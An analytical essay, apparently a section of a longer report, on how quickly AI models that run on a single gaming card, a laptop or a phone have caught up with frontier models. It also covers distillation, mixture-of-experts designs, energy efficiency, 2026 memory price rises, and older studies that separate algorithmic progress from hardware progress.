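The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. It used R1's answers to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, whose scores appear in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026):

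| Model | Contest mathematics (AIME) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the largest of the distilled models kept most of R1's score with about a twentieth of the memory. Alibaba's own version of the same 32-billion-parameter model had scored 47% on GPQA Diamond four months earlier. The distilled model scored 15 points higher at the same size, although it also writes out long reasoning before it answers.

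Epoch AI estimates that a developer needs around 4 billion tokens of text to distil R1, far fewer than the trillions used to train a modern model from scratch.

The general saving from distillation is less certain. In Epoch AI's comparison, the R1 models needed several times less training compute to reach a given GPQA Diamond score, but orders of magnitude less on MATH, another mathematics test. This difference suggests that distillation passes on some skills much better than others. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the saving is several-fold across a broad set of skills. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep all of the teacher's abilities.

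Distillation also depends on access to a better model. A developer can't collect a frontier model's answers until the model is offered to customers, so a company that keeps its best model for itself or a few selected customers would slow the progress of small models.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides the largest part of each layer into many smaller networks, called "experts". For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and picks a few. Only those run, and the model adds their results, weighted by the router's scores. The names of such models often give both the total and the active number of parameters. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token.

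Using only some of the experts for each token saves time but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be ready. A mixture-of-experts model therefore takes about as much memory as an ordinary, or *dense*, model with the same total number of parameters (Couch, 2026, *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*).

On rented servers, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B produces 170 tokens a second, about 3.5 times as many as the 48 from the dense Qwen3.8 27B, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*. At two operations per active parameter, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B needs 6 billion operations per token, compared with 54 billion for the dense model.

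But a dense model makes better use of a small memory. In April 2026 the dense Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, while the larger mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scored 37. A mixture-of-experts version needed 122 billion parameters to reach 42. Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely on the card, and notes that this rule disadvantages mixture-of-experts designs.

A user can get around the rule by keeping most of the experts in the computer's ordinary memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes how Axel Labs used this method to run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 748 billion parameters, on a single RTX 4090. At about half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 400 GB, so whether the method is practical depends more on the price of memory than on the card. The model also usually runs much more slowly this way, because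 ordinary memory is much slower than a graphics card's.

Inkling 2 Mini, a November 2026 design from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, makes fuller use of the card's memory by passing each token through the same layers repeatedly. This gives it the effect of 48 steps without storing 48 separate layers. According to Xataka's *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor*, it equals Qwen3.8 27B on the Intelligence Index with a fifth of the active parameters. It writes 38% more tokens but needs about 2.8 times less computation overall. It takes up about 20 GB, which fits easily on a 32 GB card but is not much less than Qwen3.8 27B needs.

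Most of the improvement at a fixed memory size must have come from better training text, distillation, reinforcement learning and letting the models reason at length, because neither quantization nor mixture of experts accounts for it. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 with reasoning and 37 without, but used about four times as many output tokens. Gemma 4 31B, Google's model of April 2026, gained seven points with reasoning and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

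### The lag in 2026

Epoch AI's data end in August 2025. The Intelligence Index covers later models, but Artificial Analysis often replaces its tests with harder ones, so a score means little without the version. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August 2026 and 20 in November, although the model hadn't changed. The version used in November combines nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, and several are long computer tasks.

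In the version in use in April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B scored the same as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, and Gemma 4 31B scored the same as GPT-5 at its low setting. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Qwen3.5 in early 2026 and Gemma 4 around the start of April, so the lags were about seven and eight months. They could be longer, since another frontier model may have reached those scores before GPT-5.

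Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August, one point below GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with 753 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). In June, GLM-5.2 had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, according to the personal web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). GPT-5.4 must therefore date from early March or before, which puts one card between five and six months behind the frontier.

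Each step compares scores within one version, but linking the steps gives only an approximate comparison. GLM-5.2's score was 51 in June and 53 in August, so something in the testing had changed. Qwen3.8 27B also scored a point lower, so an earlier frontier model may already have reached its level.

On GPQA Diamond, the lag seems to have grown a little. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% in March 2025 and 85% in a June version, and Qwen3.5 27B scored 86% at least eight months later. Alibaba Cloud reports 87.8% for Qwen3.6-27B, which was in use by early May 2026, while xAI's Grok 4 had reached 87% in July 2025. Qwen reports 89.2% for its Qwen3.8 27B. The last two Qwen scores are the developer's own, and scores this high leave little room to tell models apart.

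Together, the comparisons give a lag of five to ten months for 2026, about the same as in 2025. Small models and frontier models both improved very quickly.

Small models kept improving after August. By November, Nanbeige4.3-33B was slightly ahead of Qwen3.8 27B, by 306 to 303, on a separate scale in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. On the same scale, K2 Horizon 7B scored 263 and Gemma 4 31B scored 254. K2 Horizon 7B had overtaken Gemma 4 31B, one of April's best small models, within about seven months and with less than a quarter of the parameters.

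### Open-weight models of any size

Part of the lag on one card is the lag of open-weight models behind proprietary ones. Epoch AI earlier estimated that lag at 5 to 22 months. The 2026 web page applied one version of the Intelligence Index to 324 open-weight models and kept the 23 that scored higher than every earlier one. For each, it found the first proprietary model with at least the same score. The lag was longest in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus after 9.8 months. It has since shortened to between 2 and 3.5 months.

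Epoch AI's April 2026 essay, which uses a different combination of tests, describes the lag of open models as roughly constant. Part of the disagreement may come from the index, which scored old models on tests meant for today's best. According to the web page, the ranking of the weakest models is unreliable.

A gap of this kind can also be measured only for levels that open models have already reached. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody knew how long open models would take to reach that score.

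GLM-5.2 would take up about 400 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which would require 17 cards with 24 GB each. About two months later, an Alibaba model with 1/28 as many parameters came within a point of GLM-5.2's score. This suggests that home users spend most of the delay waiting for any open-weight model to reach a given level, and that fitting that performance onto one card adds only a few months.

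### Whether a matched score means equal ability

Small models often match a larger model's overall score but have different strengths. Artificial Analysis also gave the April models a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, while GPT-5 scored −10 at both settings. Storing facts takes parameters, and small models have fewer of them. Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30. On multi-step tasks, Qwen3.5 27B did better than GPT-5 at the medium setting, scoring 55 to GPT-5's 46.

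Epoch AI's data also contain a possible example of the tuning to tests that it suspects in small models. Hunyuan 4B, a Chinese model from August 2025 with 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above o1-mini's 60%. On MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, it scored 52% and o1-mini scored 74%. Training on many science problems could produce this pattern without any intent to game the test, but a lag based on GPQA Diamond alone would still make the model look better than it is.

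Scores also depend on who runs the test. The distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 59% on GPQA Diamond in the table above, but 48% in Epoch AI's 2025 data, which relied mostly on independent tests.

The longer lag on LM Arena fits these doubts, since its ratings come from users' votes on answers to their own questions. In one case, it took 16 months for a model on one card to overtake a frontier model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4. But users also vote based on tone and general knowledge, so the extra five months can't all be attributed to tuning.

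Long answers leave less memory for the model itself. Epoch AI's memory estimate allowed for 8,000 tokens, but reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which requires a KV cache of about 16 GB. At that length, the largest model that fits on a 24 GB card drops from 27 billion parameters to 11 billion, and on a 32 GB card from 42 billion to 25 billion. By this count, EXAONE 4.0 32B doesn't fit on either card. Programmers can shrink the cache, so the true limits are probably higher, but the published scores come from models that had all the memory they needed.

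Computer tasks with many steps need even more. On the November 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8 27B took 28.8 minutes per task at 64 tokens a second, or about 110,000 output tokens. Keeping all of them in the cache would take almost 90 GB at Epoch AI's rate. Newer models store less per token, and a program can discard old reasoning, but a home user will often have to work with less text than the tests allowed.

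Georgi Gerganov, who wrote a popular program for running models at home, used Qwen3.6-27B for coding almost daily in spring 2026, partly on an RTX 5090. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he called it a helpful tool for small tasks, but "nothing really impressive".

The LM Arena trends also can't continue indefinitely. Ratings of the best models on one card rose by 125 Elo points a year and those of the frontier by 80, so the gap shrank by 45 points a year. At the end of the data, GPT-5 was rated 1,461 and the best model on one card 1,382. With a 79-point gap, voters would prefer the small model's answer about 39% of the time. At 45 points a year, the gap would close in about 21 months, around May 2027. The best small model can't then overtake the frontier, because the frontier is the best model of any size. Before that date, ratings on one card must start rising more slowly or frontier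 ratings must start rising faster.

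## Language models on laptops and phones

The gaming cards in Epoch AI's study changed little while the models that ran on them improved. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, varies the hardware even less. For five dates between May 2024 and May 2026, it lists the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. The model had to fit in memory after quantization and generate at least five tokens a second. All scores come from the same version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

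| Date | Model | Memory for parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | about 40 GB | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | about 40 GB | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | about 40 GB | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 63 GB | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81 GB | 47 |

The March 2025 entry does not follow the author's rule. The laptop could still run Qwen 2.5 72B, so the best score at that date should be 16.

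Apple raised the speed at which the laptop's processor reads memory from 400 to 614 GB a second, which lets models write faster. But essentially all of the rise in the score came from better models, because the 2024 laptop could have run the 2026 models too. Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 46 in May 2026, takes up 15 GB, so the 2024 laptop could write up to 27 tokens a second with it.

Mixture-of-experts models suit this kind of machine, which has far more memory than a gaming card but reads it more slowly. On the M4 Max version of the laptop, a dense model with 70 billion parameters generated 8 to 12 tokens a second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, generated 40 to 60.

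By May 2026, the extra memory made little difference to scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash used five times as much memory as Qwen3.6 27B and scored one point higher. Even that lead is doubtful for compressed copies, because Artificial Analysis tested the uncompressed models. The author estimates that a 4-bit copy typically scores one to three points lower than the original, and that DeepSeek's copy loses slightly more because it stores most of its parameters in about 2 bits.

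### Why the score did not "double"

The post describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, more than twice the pace of Moore's law. Unlike the transistor counts in Moore's law, the index is an average of test results, so a doubled score doesn't mean doubled intelligence. Scores also depend on which tests Artificial Analysis includes, and they drop when it switches to harder ones.

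Other ways of expressing the same rise give quite different rates. If the index is read as a percentage of available points, the share of points lost fell from 90% to 53%, which is a halving every 31 months. The ratio of points won to points lost rose from 0.11 to 0.89, a doubling every 8 months. The post's own doubling time would take the score to 102 by May 2027, on a scale that stops at 100. (The author forecasts 75 for that date, which doesn't follow from the doubling time.)

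Few people own a laptop with 128 GB of memory, but a much cheaper one with 16 GB can now run a model that reaches expert level on at least one test. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 78.8% on GPQA Diamond for a model with 12 billion parameters, compared with about 70% for specialists with PhDs. The quantized version fits on such a laptop because it takes up only 7.65 GB. Long answers need little extra memory, since most of the model's layers use only the last 1,024 tokens. The KV cache, which stores data about earlier tokens, takes about 0.3 GB for 32,000 tokens, whereas Epoch AI had allowed 7.1 GB for 8,000.

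OpenAI's o1 first passed the specialists' score in December 2024, and Google DeepMind's report dates from July 2026. On this test, expert-level performance therefore took at most 19 months to reach an ordinary laptop, and possibly less if another small model reached 70% earlier.

### Accuracy per watt and per joule

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how many questions local models can answer and how much power they use. It tested more than 20 models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token, on hardware ranging from Apple's M4 Max to data-centre chips. The queries were 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and 38,500 questions from two multiple-choice tests.

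For the chat prompts, a language model judged each answer against one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. An answer counted as correct if the judge rated it at least as good as Qwen3-235B's, which is a lower bar than matching the best proprietary model's answers.

The paper's headline figure, that local models can answer 88.7% of the queries, counts a query as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right. On a test with ten options per question, such as MMLU-Pro, if 20 programs guessed independently, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models do much better than guessing and often make the same mistakes, so this comparison exaggerates how much the counting method inflates the figure. Still, to benefit from the variety, a user would have to keep many models and know which one to use for each query.

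The best single model, gpt-oss-120B, answered 71.3% of queries correctly, averaged over the four sets. It scored 89% on the chat prompts, 65% on the reasoning questions and 52% on SuperGPQA, a test covering 285 graduate subjects.

The researchers compared it with the best local models and hardware of earlier years:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120B |
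| Hardware | Quadro RTX 6000, 24 GB | RTX 6000 Ada, 48 GB | Apple M4 Max, 128 GB |
| Correct answers | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 |
| Implied power draw | 293 watts | 271 watts | 171 watts |

Accuracy per watt is the share of correct answers divided by the chip's average power draw, so the last row follows from the two above it. Over the two years, accuracy rose 3.1-fold and power draw fell 1.7-fold, so accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold. Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit the accuracy gain to models and the lower power draw to hardware.

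A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second, so accuracy per joule also depends on how long an answer takes. If a new chip draws the same power but finishes in a third of the time, accuracy per watt stays the same and accuracy per joule triples.

| Measure | Total gain | Models | Hardware | Hardware's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per watt | 5.3-fold | 3.1-fold | 1.7-fold | 32% |
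| Accuracy per joule | 18-fold | about 3-fold | 5.9-fold | 61% |

Models account for more of the improvement than hardware when it is measured per watt, but less when it is measured per joule. The models' contribution is about the same in both, but newer machines finish about 3.5 times sooner, which only the per-joule measure counts. Watts matter for a thin laptop that can't get rid of much heat. Joules determine battery life and the electricity bill, so they are the better guide to the cost of an answer, but neither measure includes the price of the machine.

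Part of the gain attributed to better models also depended on larger memory. At 63 GB, gpt-oss-120B could not have run on the 24 GB card from 2023. Qwen3-14B would have fitted on that card, and it answered 60% of the queries, 2.6 times Mixtral's share. Better models could therefore have produced at least a 2.6-fold gain without new hardware.

The hardware factor may include some model progress. Mixtral uses about 12.9 billion parameters for each token, while gpt-oss-120B uses 5.1 billion and so should answer faster on any machine.

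The models' factor also can't keep growing at this pace, because it is a ratio of two percentages, and going from 71.3% to 100% would multiply it by only 1.4. Later efficiency gains would have to come from lower power use or faster answers, including through smaller models that are just as accurate.

Running a model locally doesn't necessarily save energy. On the same models, Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times the M4 Max's accuracy per joule when both processed one query at a time. A data centre can also process many queries together, and processing 64 at once raised accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold in the researchers' tests.

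### Ability per parameter

On a machine with little memory, it matters how many parameters a given skill requires. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, tracks this with a measure called *capability density*:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ the model's actual parameters

A model with 3 billion parameters has a density of 2 if it scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion would. The paper claims that the density of the best open models doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows about 11-fold a year.

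Google's Gemma models allow a rough check of the Densing Law. Gemma 3 27B came out in March 2025. At the law's pace, a model with about 2.1 billion parameters should have matched it by April 2026. Google released Gemma 4 that month, and Google DeepMind reports that the smallest version, E2B, roughly matches Gemma 3 27B.

| Test | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 43.4% | 58.6% | 42.4% |
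| AIME 2026 (contest mathematics) | 37.5% | 42.5% | 20.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 44.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 60.0% | 69.4% | 67.6% |

The "E" in E2B stands for "effective". According to Google DeepMind's model card, E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters but 5.1 billion in total. Most of the difference is in large lookup tables, from which the model uses only a few numbers for each token. If E2B does match Gemma 3 27B, density doubled every 3.7 months counting effective parameters and every 5.4 months counting all parameters.

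Unlike Gemma 3 27B, the smaller E2B reasons at length before it answers, so users wait longer for a response. E2B is well ahead of the larger model in mathematics and programming but behind on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests this weakness by putting factual questions to 100 open-weight models dating from September 2023 to June 2026. Scores rose by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 4.5 points with each doubling. If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts too, models of the same size should gain about 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or about 15 a year. The actual gain was about 1.6 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero.

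The study accepts that density has risen on reasoning tests but disputes that the Densing Law holds for all abilities. *Densing Law of LLMs* notes that no one can yet measure a model's absolute ability, so the densities it reports depend on the chosen tests and reference model. A model on a small device may soon reason as well as an old frontier model while containing less knowledge. Access to a search engine would help fill that gap, but the device would then need an internet connection.

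### What runs on a phone

Memory is the main limit on running language models on phones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list Apple's iPhone 16 Pro as having 8 GB of memory, which it can read at 60 GB a second, about a ninth as fast as the M4 Max. A model must share that 8 GB with the operating system and other apps.

Google designed E2B and E4B for such devices. Its phone versions store parameters in a mixture of 2 and 4 bits, which reduces the effective parameters to 0.8 GB for E2B and 2.3 GB for E4B. Actual use is higher. Google's *Gemma 4*, a page for developers, gives these measurements for an iPhone 17 Pro using its graphics processor:

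| | E2B | E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the file | 2.58 GB | 3.65 GB |
| Peak memory | 1.45 GB | 3.38 GB |
| Tokens written per second | 56 | 25 |
| Wait for the first token | 0.3 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra was about as fast, at 52 and 22 tokens a second. Both speeds are faster than most people read, but the test scores come from models that reason before they answer. If E4B generated 20,000 tokens to answer a hard question, the iPhone would take more than 13 minutes.

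Google DeepMind compares these two models only with other Gemma models, so we need scores from elsewhere to see when frontier models reached the same level. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54% on GPQA Diamond in June 2024. E4B scored 58.6% 22 months later.

Adding two shorter lags gives a similar estimate of 19 to 25 months. Models that run on one gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in 2025, and E2B roughly matched a good single-card model after another 13 months.

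Including Hunyuan 4B, an August 2025 model, would shorten the lag to 14 months, but its scores are too uneven to be a good guide to general ability.

Phones therefore probably lag behind the frontier by a little under two years on science questions at this level. The estimate is uncertain because it compares Google's own scores for uncompressed models with Epoch AI's scores for older models. Google DeepMind reports that compression has a minimal effect on quality, but the compression is severe. The lag is almost certainly longer for factual knowledge.

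Neither of these Gemma models reaches the specialists' 70% on GPQA Diamond. A better candidate is K2 Horizon 7B, which had overtaken the larger Gemma 4 31B on Artificial Analysis's scale by November 2026. At 4 bits per weight it would take up about 3.8 GB, and a phone with the iPhone 16 Pro's memory speed could run it at no more than 16 tokens a second. If its overall score carries over to GPQA Diamond, where Gemma 4 31B scores 84%, the lag at expert level was at most about 23 months.

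Apple builds its own models into its phones. Its technical report (Apple, 2025) describes an on-device model with about 3 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bits. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the phone model matched two open models with 4 billion parameters. It also reported that Apple's larger server model fell short of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the phone model was presumably further behind.

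For 2026, Apple announced two new models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger model would need about 10 GB of working memory, more than an iPhone 16 Pro has. Apple therefore keeps the model in the phone's flash storage and copies only the parts needed at the time into working memory.

An ordinary mixture-of-experts model can't run with its experts kept in flash storage, because flash is too slow to supply new ones for every token. Apple's model selects a set of experts when it processes the request and changes them only occasionally while it generates the response. It uses 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, depending on the task.

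It isn't possible to tell when frontier models first performed as well as Apple's. Human graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model's answers on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%, but both models are Apple's. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, a newsletter article, lists the test performance of Apple's larger model as undisclosed.

### When memory became more expensive

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the memory available on local AI hardware grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, or 45% a year. Memory prices had been falling, but they rose in 2026 because AI data centres need the same kinds of memory chips as phones and laptops, and the few companies that make these chips gave priority to AI customers.

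The price of DRAM, the working memory in nearly all devices, rose by as much as 98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market-research firm TrendForce cited in The Straits Times' *Apple raises prices of MacBooks, iPads as memory costs skyrocket*. TrendForce expected a further rise of 58% to 63% in the second quarter. Together, the two increases would more than triple the price in six months.

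TrendForce estimates that the 8 GB of working memory and 256 GB of storage common in phones nearly tripled in price in the year to early 2026. Memory rose from 10–15% of the cost of a phone's parts to 30–40%. If memory starts at 12.5% of that cost, tripling its price raises the total cost of the parts by 25%.

Apple raised the starting prices of its computers in June 2026, as PetaPixel's *AI Data Centers Claim Another Victim* (2026) reports:

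| Computer | Old price | New price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Neo | $599 | $699 | 17% |
| MacBook Pro | $1,699 | $1,999 | 18% |
| Mac Studio with M4 Max | $1,999 | $2,499 | 25% |
| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | $3,999 | $5,299 | 33% |

*Intelligence per Watt* uses the M4 Max chip to represent 2025. When the same machine costs 25% more, each dollar buys 20% fewer operations. At the pace Pilz and colleagues found for AI chips, a dollar would have bought about 41% more operations after a year.

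Phone prices then rose too. Marketplace's *AI infrastructure is making smartphones pricier* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research, which found that existing models cost about 15% more in 2026 and new models cost 25% more than those launched a year earlier. The iPhone 18 Pro's starting price was $100 higher than its predecessor's, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*.

The evidence that devices have less memory is thinner and consists mostly of forecasts. In December 2025 the research firm IDC (2025) expected new flagship phones to stay at 12 GB of working memory instead of moving to 16 GB. *Smartphone Bill Of Materials Could Rise By Up To 25%* (Sohail) mentions an earlier report that entry-level phones with 4 GB could return. In one actual case, Motorola's Edge phone of June 2026 has 128 GB of storage, half as much as the previous version, and costs $50 more. Phones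 keep model files in storage, but 128 GB is still plenty for a file of 3 or 4 GB.

A return to phones with 4 GB of working memory would matter more, because E4B uses up to 3.38 GB and would leave only about 0.6 GB for everything else on the phone. E2B might still fit.

Higher prices also slow the replacement of old phones. IDC (2026) forecast in February that phone sales would fall 12.9% in 2026, and that memory prices would not return to 2025 levels within its forecast period. By November, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) put the fall in phone processor shipments at almost a fifth. New memory factories are due to open in 2028, but the manufacturer SK Hynix expects supply to remain short through 2030.

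So far, smaller models have more than made up for the rise in memory prices. Gemma 3 27B needed about 14.6 GB for its parameters at 4 bits, and E2B needs 0.8 GB of working memory, an 18-fold reduction in 13 months. If the price per gigabyte tripled over that period, the cost of the memory needed for roughly the same level of performance still fell to a sixth of what it was. On a log scale, smaller models account for 161% of that fall and hardware prices for −61%. Some memory chips rose tenfold in price, but even with that increase, the memory E2B needs would cost only a little over half as much as Gemma 3 27B's did.

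## Studies that measure several fields by one method

The estimates for chess, Go, images and language use different measures, so it is hard to tell whether algorithms mattered more in one field than in another. A few researchers have applied a single method to many fields.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) is the earliest of these studies still in wide use. It covers logic solvers, game programs (chess and Go), the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation software and early machine learning. Grace concluded that gains from better algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms supplied between a third and a half of the total. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats this estimate "with low confidence" and notes that the estimate covers nothing after 2013.

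### Subtracting the hardware

For games, Grace subtracted the estimated contribution of hardware from the total gain. The best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, but her sources' estimates of how much of that came from hardware vary widely. The last column below assumes that hardware doubles in speed every two years.

| Evidence | Points per doubling | Hardware's part of 50 points a year |
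|---|---|---|
| The chess machine Belle playing itself in the 1970s | 77 | 77% |
| Estimates on chess forums, for processor speed | 60 | 60% |
| The SSDF's change of computer in 2008, taken whole | 40 | 40% |
| The same change, processor speed only | 0–30 | 0–30% |

The first row comes from an experiment by Ken Thompson, Belle's inventor. Each extra level of search added about 200 points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above 2,000. Searching one level deeper requires roughly six times the speed. The third row is the 120 points that the average program gained in 2008, spread over one doubling of processor speed and two doublings of the number of cores. For the fourth row, Grace subtracted her estimates of the gains from the extra cores and from new 64-bit software, which left almost nothing.

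Her estimate that hardware supplied about half is a reasonable middle value, but the evidence would also fit a quarter or three-quarters. The rating lists add more noise. On one list, all the leading engines lost about 200 points at the start of 2012. Their software had not become worse, so the list's keepers had presumably changed their method.

Go programs had improved by about one *stone* a year, meaning that each year they needed one fewer of the extra stones a weaker player places before the game. In tests that varied a program's computing power, each doubling added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and fewer at the top. At one doubling every two years, hardware would add 50 points a year. A later estimate put the programs' total gain at 84 points a year, so hardware would account for about 60% of it.

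That figure is uncertain too. One of the two tests used a 9-by-9 board, while the recorded gain of a stone a year comes mostly from full-sized boards. Much of the data came from a Go server where programs could run on any machine, and their owners tended to use better machines for important tournaments. Progress was also uneven. In one series of matches against strong teenagers, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but didn't change in three other years.

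Outside games, software gains vary more widely than the range of 50% to 100% of hardware gains suggests. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years cuts the time for a task by 29% a year. Programs that solve optimisation problems with whole-number quantities halved their time every year through software alone, which is twice the hardware gain on a log scale. For logic solvers, Grace's tables show times falling by 12% to 29% a year depending on the kind of problem, but her conclusion gives a figure of about 10%, which would be 30% of the hardware gain on the same scale.

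Grace warns that people tend to notice a field because its algorithms improved quickly. Her physics figures, for example, come from a report that argued for funding large simulations. She advises treating many of the estimates as optimistic.

### Fitting performance to computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, worked from the other end. For five fields they collected the performance of systems over several decades and the computing power each had used, and fitted a straight line:

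performance = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computing power)

The coefficient *b* is the gain in performance from ten times as much computing. The "share explained" is the regression's R², the fraction of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

| Field | Gain from 10 times the computing | Data points | Share explained | Yearly growth in computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% | 38% |
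| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% | 95% |
| Temperature forecast, 3 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 22 | 94% | 51% |
| Temperature forecast, 7 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.30°F | 18 | 73% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% | 145% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% | 70% |

The logarithm means that performance rises by equal steps when computing is multiplied by equal factors. For example, each extra ply of a chess search multiplies the number of positions, and a weather model that halves the distance between grid points in all three dimensions needs eight times the computation.

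Steady progress in weather forecasting required exponential growth in computing. The error in three-day temperature forecasts fell by 2.8°F between 1972 and 2017, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F. Growth of 51% a year multiplies computing by ten about eight times over those 45 years. At 0.33°F for each tenfold increase, that accounts for about 2.6°F of the improvement.

For games, part of the pattern comes from the rating scale, because Elo is logarithmic. A lead of 242 Elo points means that the stronger player scores about four times as much as the opponent, so ten times the computing multiplies that ratio by about four. That sounds much less like diminishing returns than "a linear gain for exponential effort".

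### Does computing power get credit for algorithms?

Chess programs improved while computers became faster, so a line fitted to ratings against computing power also includes the effect of any better algorithms that arrived at the same time. The calendar year would probably predict the ratings well too. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they credit the gains to "computing power (and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". They argue that the effect is causal because engineers in these fields run experiments before they buy a larger machine. For instance, the American weather agency NOAA can let a forecast run for two hours instead of one to see the effect of doubling the computation. Such experiments show that more computing helps, but not that it caused all of the improvement associated with it.

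If computing drives performance, a large jump in computing should come with a large jump in performance. When Thompson and colleagues compared changes instead of levels, the share of variation in performance explained by computing fell from 88% to 3% in chess and from 49% to 24% in Go. The chess coefficient fell from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, so it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. For temperature, only the three-day forecast still showed a clear effect. This test is strict, because programmers may need years to make use of a new machine, and taking differences magnifies errors in the data. In chess, it also uses 82 observations, while the comparison of levels uses 31. But it shows that most of the close fit in chess comes from computing and performance both rising over time.

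Holding the program fixed is a better test of how much computing contributes. Belle gained 200 points from running six times faster, which is equivalent to about 257 points for ten times the speed, slightly more than the regression's 242. Computing alone could therefore account for the slope for the weak programs of the 1970s. The SSDF's change of machine in 2008 implies a smaller gain of about 133 points for ten times the computing, and Hippke's experiments with Stockfish show the gain shrinking further at high speeds. Around half of the regression's slope at modern strengths must therefore come from better software.

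Protein folding allows the same comparison. The five data points include DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold2, which combined large amounts of computing with new methods. Thompson and colleagues also had results from Rosetta@home, a project run on volunteers' computers, in which only the amount of computing changed. In the text, they report a gain of 3% from ten times the computing for the hardest proteins, but their table gives 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 points out of 100. Even the larger figure is less than half of the 6.7 points in the main regression. Computing still explained 77% of the variation in the Rosetta test because nothing else varied, so a high share explained does not show that the effect is large.

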